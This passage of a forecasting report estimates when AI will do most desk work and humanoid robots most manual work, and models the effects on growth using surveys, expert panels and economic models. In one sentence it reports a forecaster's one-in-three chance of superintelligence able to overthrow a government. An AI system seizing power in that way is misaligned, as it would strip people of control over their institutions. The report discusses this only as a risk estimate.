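Stages overlap in practice. Waymo expanded on city streets before its cars could handle freeways, and humanoid makers are building factories while their robots still need help. Suppose AI does most desk work by the end of 2030 and robots gain the needed skill by the end of 2032. Reliability work starts a year before the robots gain that skill and finishes in 2034. Production starts to expand in 2032, two years before the robots are fully reliable, and reaches the target in 2042. The overlaps cut the total from 15 years to 12.

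That schedule is demanding because the number of humanoids in use would have to grow about 1.8-fold each year from the 8.5 million expected at the end of 2035, faster than electric car sales grew. If simpler machines took half the manual work first, humanoids would need to do only half of what remained, but this would shorten the schedule by little more than a year.

Binder's scenario is faster, though less so than the phrase "industrial explosion" suggests. If makers built 30 million robots in the fourth year and doubled production every year after that, the total would pass 500 million after just over seven years. Any time needed to make the robots skilled and reliable would be additional.

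Adding up all the low figures, or all the high ones, is a common mistake that makes the likely range too wide, because it assumes every stage goes well or every stage goes badly. If the stages were independent, their deviations from the central figures would combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. That puts the high end √(3² + 4² + 10²), or about 11 years, above the central total and the low end about 7 years below it. Subtracting three years for overlap gives a range of 5 to 23 years. The stages aren't fully independent, because better AI would shorten all of them, so the real range is somewhat wider.

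### A software slowdown in the 2030s

A slowdown could lengthen or shorten the lag, depending on when it comes. If AI does most desk work by the end of 2030, and the pace of progress halves two years later because spending on compute levels off, the last two years of reliability work would take four. Mass production could then slip by up to two years, raising the lag from 12 years to as many as 14.

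If the slowdown comes before the desk-work milestone, it also delays the start of the lag. Suppose it pushes that milestone from 2034 to 2036. Robot makers would spend the extra two years collecting data, testing joints and building factories. If that work saved them one year after the milestone, the lag would fall from 12 years to 11, but the robots would arrive in 2047 instead of 2046, so a short lag is not always a sign of fast robot progress.

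### A working estimate

A reasonable median for the lag is 12 years, with an 80% range of 5 to 25. Robots would become capable and reliable enough for most manual work after about four of those years, and manufacturers would need the other eight to build enough of them. A median of about eight years is more suitable for a forecaster who expects AI to greatly speed up its own progress.

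## Checking the forecast against surveys, panels and past predictions

Other people's forecasts can show whether an estimate is far from what well-informed people expect. These forecasts are not fully independent, because most forecasters study the same benchmarks and trend lines. A survey records the spread of opinion at one moment, and a panel that answers the same questions repeatedly also shows how opinion is changing. Only forecasts whose dates have passed can show whether a group tends to predict events too early or too late.

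### What researchers said about scaling in 2025

People who doubt that scaling will produce AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI (2025) asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Fortune (2025) treated the result as support for Yann LeCun, who had just made a similar claim about language models.

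Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly academics and 19% worked in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% figure could be based on well below 475 people.

The 76% is a share of people, so it doesn't mean scaling has a 24% chance of working. If those 76% each gave scaling a 20% chance and everyone else gave it 70%, the average would be 32%. The question was also about a method, not a date. Someone can think scaling will never be enough and still expect the current approach to lead in 2035, perhaps because developers will have added the missing part to a large pretrained network. So the survey is weak evidence against the 70% estimate for dominance.

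Nothing since then has settled the question. Developers kept scaling, but they also relied much more on reinforcement learning, which was only starting to produce reasoning models when AAAI prepared the study. Respondents may have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning was a "current approach". Later results cast doubt on another answer. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. A few months later, language models with no symbolic program reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

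### A 69-year gap between two wordings

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would do human work better and more cheaply than people. Those asked about every task gave a 50% chance by 2047, while those asked about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The second group first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made the obstacles easier to imagine. A gap this large suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

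The group ran a newer round in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. Their median date for AI solving a mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

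### LEAP

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) holds monthly surveys of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry figures, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of forecasting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

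The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The experts' figures are conditional. Multiplying them by 80%, the chance that the condition holds, gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the date with an even chance is in the late 2050s. This is rough, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. But the definition is much stricter than AI doing most desk work at human level, which should happen earlier.

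An early LEAP question asked panellists what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for 2030. The institute first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario, but a panellist who expects 25% of colleagues to choose "rapid" might think rapid progress very unlikely. After criticism, the institute corrected its report and the post *Introducing LEAP*.

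Panellists now expect modestly larger effects from AI than before. LEAP uses a ten-level scale of technological impact by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. Both groups answered before the autumn's mathematical results.

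### Metaculus and AI forecasters

The Metaculus median for its own AGI question, November 2030, is almost 20 years earlier than LEAP's. Different definitions explain some of the gap. A system could pass the Metaculus tests, including the toy Ferrari, long before it outperformed top professionals in every desk job. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to take part.

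Metaculus forecasters raised their probability of a general-purpose robot for under $20,000 before 2030 from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. As of October 2025, Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) had an estimate, from only 23 people, of 3.47 million household humanoids sold before 2031. That looks far too high. If shipments grow at a steady rate from 50,000 in 2026 to the 500,000 estimated for 2030, the five-year total is about 1.1 million for all uses, and few of those will do housework.

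Metaculus' professional forecasters are more cautious about manual jobs. In *Laborers and Movers*, Yann Riviere points out that replacing seven million jobs would take a very large number of robots, however capable they are.

Forecasting platforms have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, although they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Even the longest of these forecasts ran only for years, so this record is little help in judging a forecast for 2045.

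AI can now provide another opinion cheaply. In Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that researchers still have to find out how well this success carries over to less conventional questions, and a 20-year forecast about robots is one of those.

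### Patel and Erdil

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) explains that early in the year he would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason is how fast AI has improved at work that a computer can check, such as mathematics, and what this implies for AI research. Patel also cites METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic as evidence that AI is already speeding up research.

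One reader objected that people who use AI at work every day see nothing like what the forecast describes. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely agrees about today's models, which lack basic learning abilities and can't automate all white-collar work. The forecast therefore depends on automated research quickly giving models these abilities. That may happen, but success in mathematics is only indirect evidence that it will.

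Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and that his median forecast for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50%. Erdil has long argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, and that AI still lacks many abilities people take for granted.

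The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees even more risk in the short term. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of his view, which is that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

These forecasts are useful mainly for the reasoning behind them. Podcast hosts invite people with interesting views, so their guests aren't a representative sample, and averaging their forecasts would be misleading. Patel's date moved by years in three months and could move again, which is a reason not to treat such dates as precise.

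### Software forecasts that have come due

Todd compared recent forecasts with what happened. Todd made some of them as a member of the LEAP panel, and the others are the panel's typical answers.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
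| METR time horizon at 80% success (most panellists) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualised revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help (most panellists) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

All five forecasts were too low, and Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. The first LEAP report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, so many of its experts were surprised too.

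Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores rise on a hard benchmark. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer, so a comparable rise from 10% would be to about 20%, not 12%.

Forecast errors were smaller for measures further from benchmarks. Panellists expected 4% of work tasks to involve AI and the actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller error than on programming. Most also correctly expected little effect on total output or employment by now. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may even prove too high.

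Company leaders, by contrast, expected progress slightly too soon. Todd's rule is that what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports a worse record, with only one of five settled predictions coming true. An AI won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but AI didn't make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents or outsmart every human by the predicted dates. The site deliberately picks the loudest claims and counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, so its score is better evidence of how reliable bold deadlines are than of where AI is heading.

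*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts held up, including those about chatbots, agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but his forecasts about politics and culture mostly didn't. This matters for the 2030s because investors, regulators and local opposition will have more influence on the pace of AI than they had in 2021.

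### Robot forecasts that have come due

Robot makers' promised dates have usually been too early. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. Waymo's whole fleet was 4,488 cars in late 2026. In July 2024, Musk said that Tesla would have useful humanoids in low production for its own use in 2025 and, hopefully, in high production for other companies in 2026. In March 2025, Tesla's target for that year was about 5,000 robots. By late 2026, Tesla had only begun early production.

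Musk also has an unusual incentive to aim high. Cone and McLoughlin (2025) note in *Are humanoid robots creepy?* that Musk reportedly won't receive his full pay package until Tesla sells a million humanoids.

Researchers without that incentive were also too optimistic. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median respondent expected machines to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee by 2022, less than six years later. Erdil now expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

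Rodney Brooks has done better by being cautious. In January 2018, he published a list of dated predictions, which he has scored every New Year since. He predicted generally available dexterous robot hands no earlier than 2030, a laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any American home no earlier than 2026, and an expensive product that could do so no earlier than 2030. These dates still look sensible. But a "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if something happens too soon, so a forecaster who is much too pessimistic can keep a good score for years. Brooks's 2025 prediction about dexterous humanoids is a better test, but it can't be scored until 2035.

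Pessimists have underestimated investment in humanoid robots. State of AI acknowledges in *Why we were wrong about humanoids* that it expected investment to trail off because companies would struggle to find a useful product. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. Banks also raised their shipment forecasts in 2026. Pessimists may still have been right to doubt that the robots would do useful work.

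Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, is more cautious than one might expect of a robot maker. In International Business Times' *Unitree Founder Says Humanoid Robots May Take a Decade To Jump* (2026), he says that truly versatile humanoids could be five to ten years away if development is slow. That range, 2031 to 2036, includes the 2033 estimate for robots that do most ordinary manual tasks with 99% success.

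### How far the errors should move an estimate

Forecasters have tended to expect progress too late in software and too early in robots, but most of the software forecasts were about test scores, while most of the robot forecasts were about products in use. People who predicted that AI would replace radiologists or join the workforce were too early, just as Musk was. The State of AI team was too pessimistic about investment in robots. The record suggests moving forecasts of test performance earlier and promises of widespread use later.

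The size of the correction is harder to determine. LEAP's even-chance date in the late 2050s is about 31 years after the survey. If the true wait were two-thirds as long, the date would be about 2047. AI reached nearly the FrontierMath score that Todd expected for 2030 in about a fifth of the expected time, and the same ratio would move LEAP's date to 2032 or 2033. Cutting the wait to a fifth is surely too large a correction for desk work, which involves customers, colleagues and tasks that no computer can check, but cutting it to two-thirds may be too small a correction, given how quickly AI has improved at freelance projects.

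For robots, the correction depends on who made the forecast. Doubling the wait a manufacturer announces is a sensible start. But the 12-year lag already allows for slow progress on reliability and production, so doubling it would count those delays twice.

### A working estimate

Recent trends alone suggest that AI will do most desk work at human level by about 2031. This date assumes a gap of two or three years after agents can complete most self-contained freelance projects. LEAP's forecasts are much later, which justifies moving the median to 2032 and keeping a long tail toward later dates. The resulting 80% range is 2028 to 2050.

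Adding the 12-year lag gives 2044 for humanoids doing most manual work at competitive cost. But both ranges extend further on the late side, so the median of the sum is later, at about 2046. A forecaster who accepts Patel's argument and the shorter lag of eight years would expect such humanoids before 2040.

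## Turning dates into forecasts of automation and growth

If AI does most desk work from about 2032 and humanoid robots do most manual work only from about 2046, desk work will be far more automated than manual work for about 14 years. Economic growth in those years will depend on how valuable extra desk work is while manual work stays scarce. Economists' forecasts range from almost no effect on growth to explosive growth, and a few assumptions explain most of that range.

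### Counting automated tasks

The simplest method comes from the economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which states that a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity in proportion to that part's size:

productivity gain = share of tasks automated × average cost saving

Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Acemoglu's estimate needs four numbers:

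1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Within ten years, companies would find it profitable to use AI on 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would cut the labour cost of these tasks by 27%.
4. Labour makes up a little over half of what the tasks cost. The published total implies about 53.5%, so the overall cost saving is 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu treats this as an upper limit, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the estimate to about 0.53%.

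All the inputs that describe AI are old. The 19.9% comes from a study of what GPT-4 could do. The 27% is the average of two experiments, one with customer service agents and one with people writing business documents, and both used models older than GPT-4. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a company often had to pay for a custom system. Now one general language model can do many jobs. The next table replaces these inputs with higher values, chosen only for illustration.

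| Input changed | Old value | New value | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.66% |
| Tasks AI can affect | 19.9% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Labour saved per task | 27% | 80% | 2.0% |
| All three | | | 17% |

No single change has a dramatic effect, but together they multiply the estimate by 26 and add about 1.6% a year to growth. A forecaster can therefore accept Acemoglu's method and still reject his conclusion.

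*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) updates the method with experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers. Newer models cut the time per task by about 8% a year, and extending that trend for a decade gives an average productivity effect of 175.1%. Multiplied by 19.9% of tasks and a labour share of 57%, this comes to about 20%. That figure is too high because it ignores which tasks are worth automating and uses a productivity gain where the formula needs a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. If people get 2.75 times as much done in an hour, each task takes 64% less labour, and the total falls to about 7%, or 1.7% if only 23% of the tasks are worth automating.

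Survey data from late 2024 also suggest that 0.66% is too low. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) cites an American survey in which workers reported time savings from generative AI equal to 1.4% of all working time. If all that time had gone into extra output, productivity would already have risen by about 0.75%. Some of it surely went into longer breaks, and people are poor judges of how much time they save, but the survey was taken only two years after ChatGPT's release.

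A more basic objection is that the task method covers only cheaper production of what the economy already makes. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this leaves out the most important ways AI could affect growth. For instance, productivity growth could double if AI made scientific research depend more on computing power. That may be right, but the task method can't test it because its formula doesn't include new products or discoveries.

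### Why manual work can hold back the whole economy

Hulten's theorem is also unreliable for large changes. If desk work became ten times as productive, the economy would soon have more designs, contracts and software than it could use, but too few people to build and repair things. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a lack of another. Two kinds of work are substitutes if it is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the scarcer one limits output.

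Suppose that desk and manual work are equal halves of the economy and the elasticity is 0.5. If A is productivity in desk work and B is productivity in manual work, both starting at 1, then:

output = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B)

Doubling desk productivity raises output by a third. A tenfold rise multiplies output by 1.8, and even unlimited desk productivity only doubles it, because the term 0.5/B remains, where B is manual productivity. If robots then double B, output doubles again. Once desk productivity is very high, the economy grows only as fast as manual productivity does, so growth forecasts depend heavily on when capable robots arrive.

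If desk productivity became unlimited and manual work did not change, output would rise to a ceiling of (1/m)^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level, where m is the manual share of the economy and σ is the elasticity.

| Manual share | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.6 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 51,000 |
| 44% | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 1,600 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 512 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 25 |

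The figures in the last column look absurd because they assume unlimited productivity. If the two kinds of work have equal shares and the elasticity is 0.9, making desk work 100 times as productive multiplies output by about 7.5, far below the ceiling of 512. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same improvement brings output to 99% of its ceiling. A forecaster can therefore expect fast growth without robots if they think the two kinds of work are nearly interchangeable, but not if they think the two are strong complements.

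Nobody has measured this elasticity directly. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, which other researchers estimated for labour and capital in American factories, and test values from 0.5 to 0.9. The elasticity could also change, because better software may turn some physical work into desk work, as when a video consultation replaces a visit to a clinic.

The manual share is easier to measure, but it depends on how manual work is defined. About 30% of American workers have to use their feet or legs at work, and 34% don't use a keyboard. Manual occupations account for 44% of jobs but only 30% of earnings, since they pay less than average. Earnings suit this formula better because its weights represent value. Including jobs that require physical presence, such as surgeon or primary school teacher, would raise the share. It would also be higher in poorer countries, where far more people work in farming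 and construction.

### How growth models treat physical work

The simple formula assumes that workers stay in their current jobs, but people who lose desk jobs can move into manual ones, which raises manual output before any robots arrive. To account for this, Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into an intelligence sector, where AI can replace people completely, and a physical sector, where workers still need machines and buildings. In their model, workers move between the two sectors until wages are equal.

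With the model's baseline numbers, moving every worker into the physical sector multiplies its workforce by 3.3 but its output by only 1.7, because the same machines have to serve more people. Wages rise at first, as cheap intelligence makes each physical worker more productive, then fall as workers crowd into the sector. Doubling the stock of physical capital makes the early rise steeper and the peak higher. If AI capital instead doubles every six months, wages rise and then level off without falling.

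Kording and Marinescu call the levelling-off "intelligence saturation". On their baseline numbers, once AI does every intelligence task, an unlimited further supply of it would raise output only about 3.2 times. As evidence, they note that computers and communications technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to growth, even when their prices were falling very fast.

Their model has weaknesses that matter for a long forecast. They define physical work to include surgery and classroom teaching, yet set its starting share of the workforce at 30%, the figure for people who use their feet or legs. They also chose two of the weights to illustrate wages that rise and then fall, so that pattern isn't a finding from data. Most important, the model holds physical capital fixed while AI multiplies. They justify this partly by the price of industrial robots, which fell from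 more than $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, or roughly 5% a year. That is slow compared with computing, but a robot foundation model could make the same arm far more useful at the same price. The saturation result is therefore a good description only until capable robots arrive.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) links growth to computing power. Users set the amount of effective compute (compute times efficiency) needed to automate every task, and how far below that level automation begins. Between those points, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. AI's output then pays for more chips and research, which automate more tasks.

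The results depend heavily on the first setting, the compute needed for full automation. Suppose full automation needs 10³³ effective FLOP, automation begins at 10²⁸, and machines already do 10% of tasks. The central estimates for compute and efficiency put the largest run of 2030 at the equivalent of about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP with today's methods, which would bring the automated share to 42%. If full automation needed 10³⁶ FLOP instead, and automation began at 10³¹, the same run would automate nothing new. Nobody knows which number is closer, so *GATE* is more useful for comparing scenarios than for producing a single growth forecast.

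The model also has no separate category for manual work. It treats a task that needs a robot as one that needs more compute, so it can't represent a world that has all the intelligence it needs but lacks actuators. Epoch AI acknowledges that the distinction between manual and other work is likely to matter a great deal, and that a lack of data could delay automation of physical tasks even when compute is plentiful. On the other hand, the model leaves out AI's effect on general research, which could make its growth estimates too low.

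In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models the economy after the transition, when AI can do all valuable work. The model assumes the robot problem is solved, with computers controlling whatever machines physical tasks require. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which can stay the same size while the economy grows. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output then grows at the same rate as the stock of computing power, or faster if AI also does research. With AI doing research, if computing power grew 10% a year and β, which measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, were 3, output would grow by 10% × (1 + 1/3), or about 13% a year.

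People could still earn wages, but no more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. Total wages would be higher than before AI, but labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo's figures give a rough estimate of how long this would take. If matching each of eight billion people takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the world's computers perform 10²¹ in total, computing power has to grow 8,000-fold before it earns half of all income. That takes about eight years if the stock grows 3.3 times a year, as AI computing capacity has recently, and 27 years if it grows 1.4 times a year. Other estimates of the brain's computing power are up to 1,000 times higher, which would mean a much longer wait.

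Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply formally in *Discussion*, disputing both the assumptions and the good news for workers. Doubling labour and compute need not double output if rare earths or other materials stay scarce. Chips have also been improving more slowly. By one measure, the yearly gain in ordinary processors' performance per dollar fell from 48% around 2000 to 8% a decade later. Automating a task can also be technically possible but too expensive. They cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for some tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating halved every year.

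In 2025 they argued that some abilities might need enormous amounts of compute, citing as one example a top AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, against a human average of 62%. That example is now outdated, because GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on the benchmark's harder successor. Their point about materials has held up better, and it applies more strongly to hundreds of millions of robots than to software.

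Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* makes the case for the fastest growth. Companies today can build more machines but not more workers, so eventually there are too few people to run the extra machines. AI and robots would remove that limit, because an economy could turn output into more workers, which would produce more output and research. Erdil and Besiroglu use "explosive growth" to mean roughly ten times today's rate, or up to 30% a year. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of such growth by 2100 at about even if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

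Growth of 30% a year is possible but would require heavy investment. If machines do all the work, the growth rate equals the share of output invested times the yearly output per dollar of machines, minus the share of machines that wear out each year. Suppose a dollar of machines produces a dollar of output a year, and machines last four years, as in the earlier example of a humanoid's hourly cost. Investing about a quarter of output, as the economy does today, would then only replace the machines that wear out, while growing 30% a year would require investing 55%. More durable or productive machines would lower that figure, though Binder's estimate of even faster growth also assumes heavy reinvestment.

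Erdil and Besiroglu list regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling AI as reasons explosive growth might not happen. Bottlenecks could also prevent it. If people still have to do 5% of the work and the elasticity is 0.5, the formula caps output at 20 times its starting level, though that would still transform the world. Economists haven't settled whether such a cap would hold. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti find that slowly improving tasks hold back growth, while Tom Davidson and colleagues find that growth could still become explosive if automation spreads quickly enough.

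### What a 2026 panel expects

The largest survey of growth forecasts so far gives much lower numbers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about the American economy. Participants first gave their ordinary forecasts, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. The table shows the median forecasts for average yearly growth in gross domestic product (GDP) from 2045 to 2049.

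| Group | Ordinary forecast | If progress is rapid | 80% range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The rapid scenario is more extreme than a reader might guess from these numbers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, says it includes AI that can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave it a 14% chance of being the best description of 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expects 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, with AI responsible for about 10 million of the lost jobs.

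By 2050, growth at the rapid rate would make the American economy only 25% larger than in the ordinary forecast. Under the bottleneck formula, automating a fifth of the tasks in each half of the economy would be enough to produce that gain. If machines do those tasks at negligible cost and workers spend their time on the rest, each half becomes 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, times as productive, and output rises by 25%. The economists' median therefore implies that over two decades, companies would use only a small part of what the machines could do.

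Economists explained this by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably, that power plants and factories take years to build, and that an ageing population and trade conflicts could offset some of the gains. These are sensible reasons to expect a delay, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s, nearly 20 years after the scenario assumes the machines exist. The economists seem unsure themselves, since their range for that scenario reaches 7%.

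The survey can't show how much robots matter, because each scenario combines progress in software with progress in robotics. No scenario described a world with excellent AI and poor robots, which is the most likely situation in the late 2030s based on the dates estimated earlier. Experts disagreed mostly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive, so better forecasts of AI progress would leave much of their disagreement unresolved.

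### What the data show so far

Software development is the best place to look for bottlenecks because AI has changed it more than any other large occupation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

The bottleneck formula can reproduce that gap. If coding is 36% of the work of making software, its productivity rises 2.8-fold and nothing else changes, output rises by 30% at an elasticity of 0.5. However productive coding became, releases could not rise by more than about 56% until AI also sped up the other 64% of the work, such as deciding what to build, reviewing it and getting it to customers. This illustrates the formula but doesn't test it, because the 36% was chosen to fit the gap. It also shows that bottlenecks can arise within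 desk work, long before robots are needed. Unlike most physical bottlenecks, these may ease quickly as AI agents learn to review software.

Data on jobs are harder to interpret. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, puts the gap between these young workers and their peers at 19%. The original study also found that pay in the exposed jobs had risen, which could mean companies were keeping fewer but more experienced people.

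Whether AI caused all of this is uncertain. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found a similar decline among young workers but no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI. Other American research finds that the mix of occupations has barely changed. If AI isn't the main cause, young workers' prospects should improve when interest rates fall or technology hiring recovers.

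The share of people in physical jobs is a useful measure for the next few years. In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can lower average wages only if that share rises. One study they cite implies that food preparation and serving, a typical physical occupation, has been losing share because companies that don't use AI are growing more slowly. If large numbers of displaced office workers start moving into care, construction and repair, automation of office work will have advanced far enough that manual work holds back the economy.

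### Four cases to 2040

The cases below combine the forecasts for scaling and robots. Scaling counts as continued if AI capability grows at about its recent pace or faster through the 2030s, whether from more compute or AI-assisted research. Robots count as early if humanoids do most manual work at competitive cost by the end of 2040.

The automation shares are illustrative and refer to work that people do today. By the end of 2040, machines do 80% of desk work if scaling continues and 50% if it slows. Robots and simpler machines do 60% of manual work if robots arrive early and 20% if they arrive late. The growth figures are based on equal weights for desk and manual work, an elasticity of 0.5, and the assumption that automated tasks cost almost nothing.

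| Case | Probability | All work automated | Output in 2040 (2026 = 1) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued scaling, early robots | 15% | 70% | 3.3 | 9.0% |
| Continued scaling, late robots | 20% | 50% | 2.0 | 5.1% |
| Slowed scaling, early robots | 10% | 55% | 2.2 | 5.9% |
| Slowed scaling, late robots | 55% | 35% | 1.5 | 3.1% |

Humanoid robots are more likely to arrive early if AI scaling continues, but they could still arrive early if it slows. The two middle cases, continued scaling with late robots and slower software with early robots, produce similar growth but very different job markets. If robots are late, manual workers are scarce and well paid until former office workers compete for their jobs. If robots are early and software is slower, warehouse and factory workers are at more risk than many professionals.

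Actual growth will probably be lower than the table shows. Machines cost money, companies take years to reorganise around them, and many rich countries will have fewer people of working age. If the elasticity were 0.3 instead of 0.5, output in the second case would rise about 1.7-fold instead of twofold. The formula leaves out discoveries made by AI, which could raise growth.

A reasonable median for American economic growth from 2027 to 2040 is 3% a year, half a point above the panel's ordinary forecast, with an 80% range of 1.8% to 7%. The upper end requires both continued scaling and early robots. There is about a 2% chance that the world economy will grow 30% in a single year before the end of 2040, because that would require robots that can do nearly all manual work and enough factories to build billions of them.
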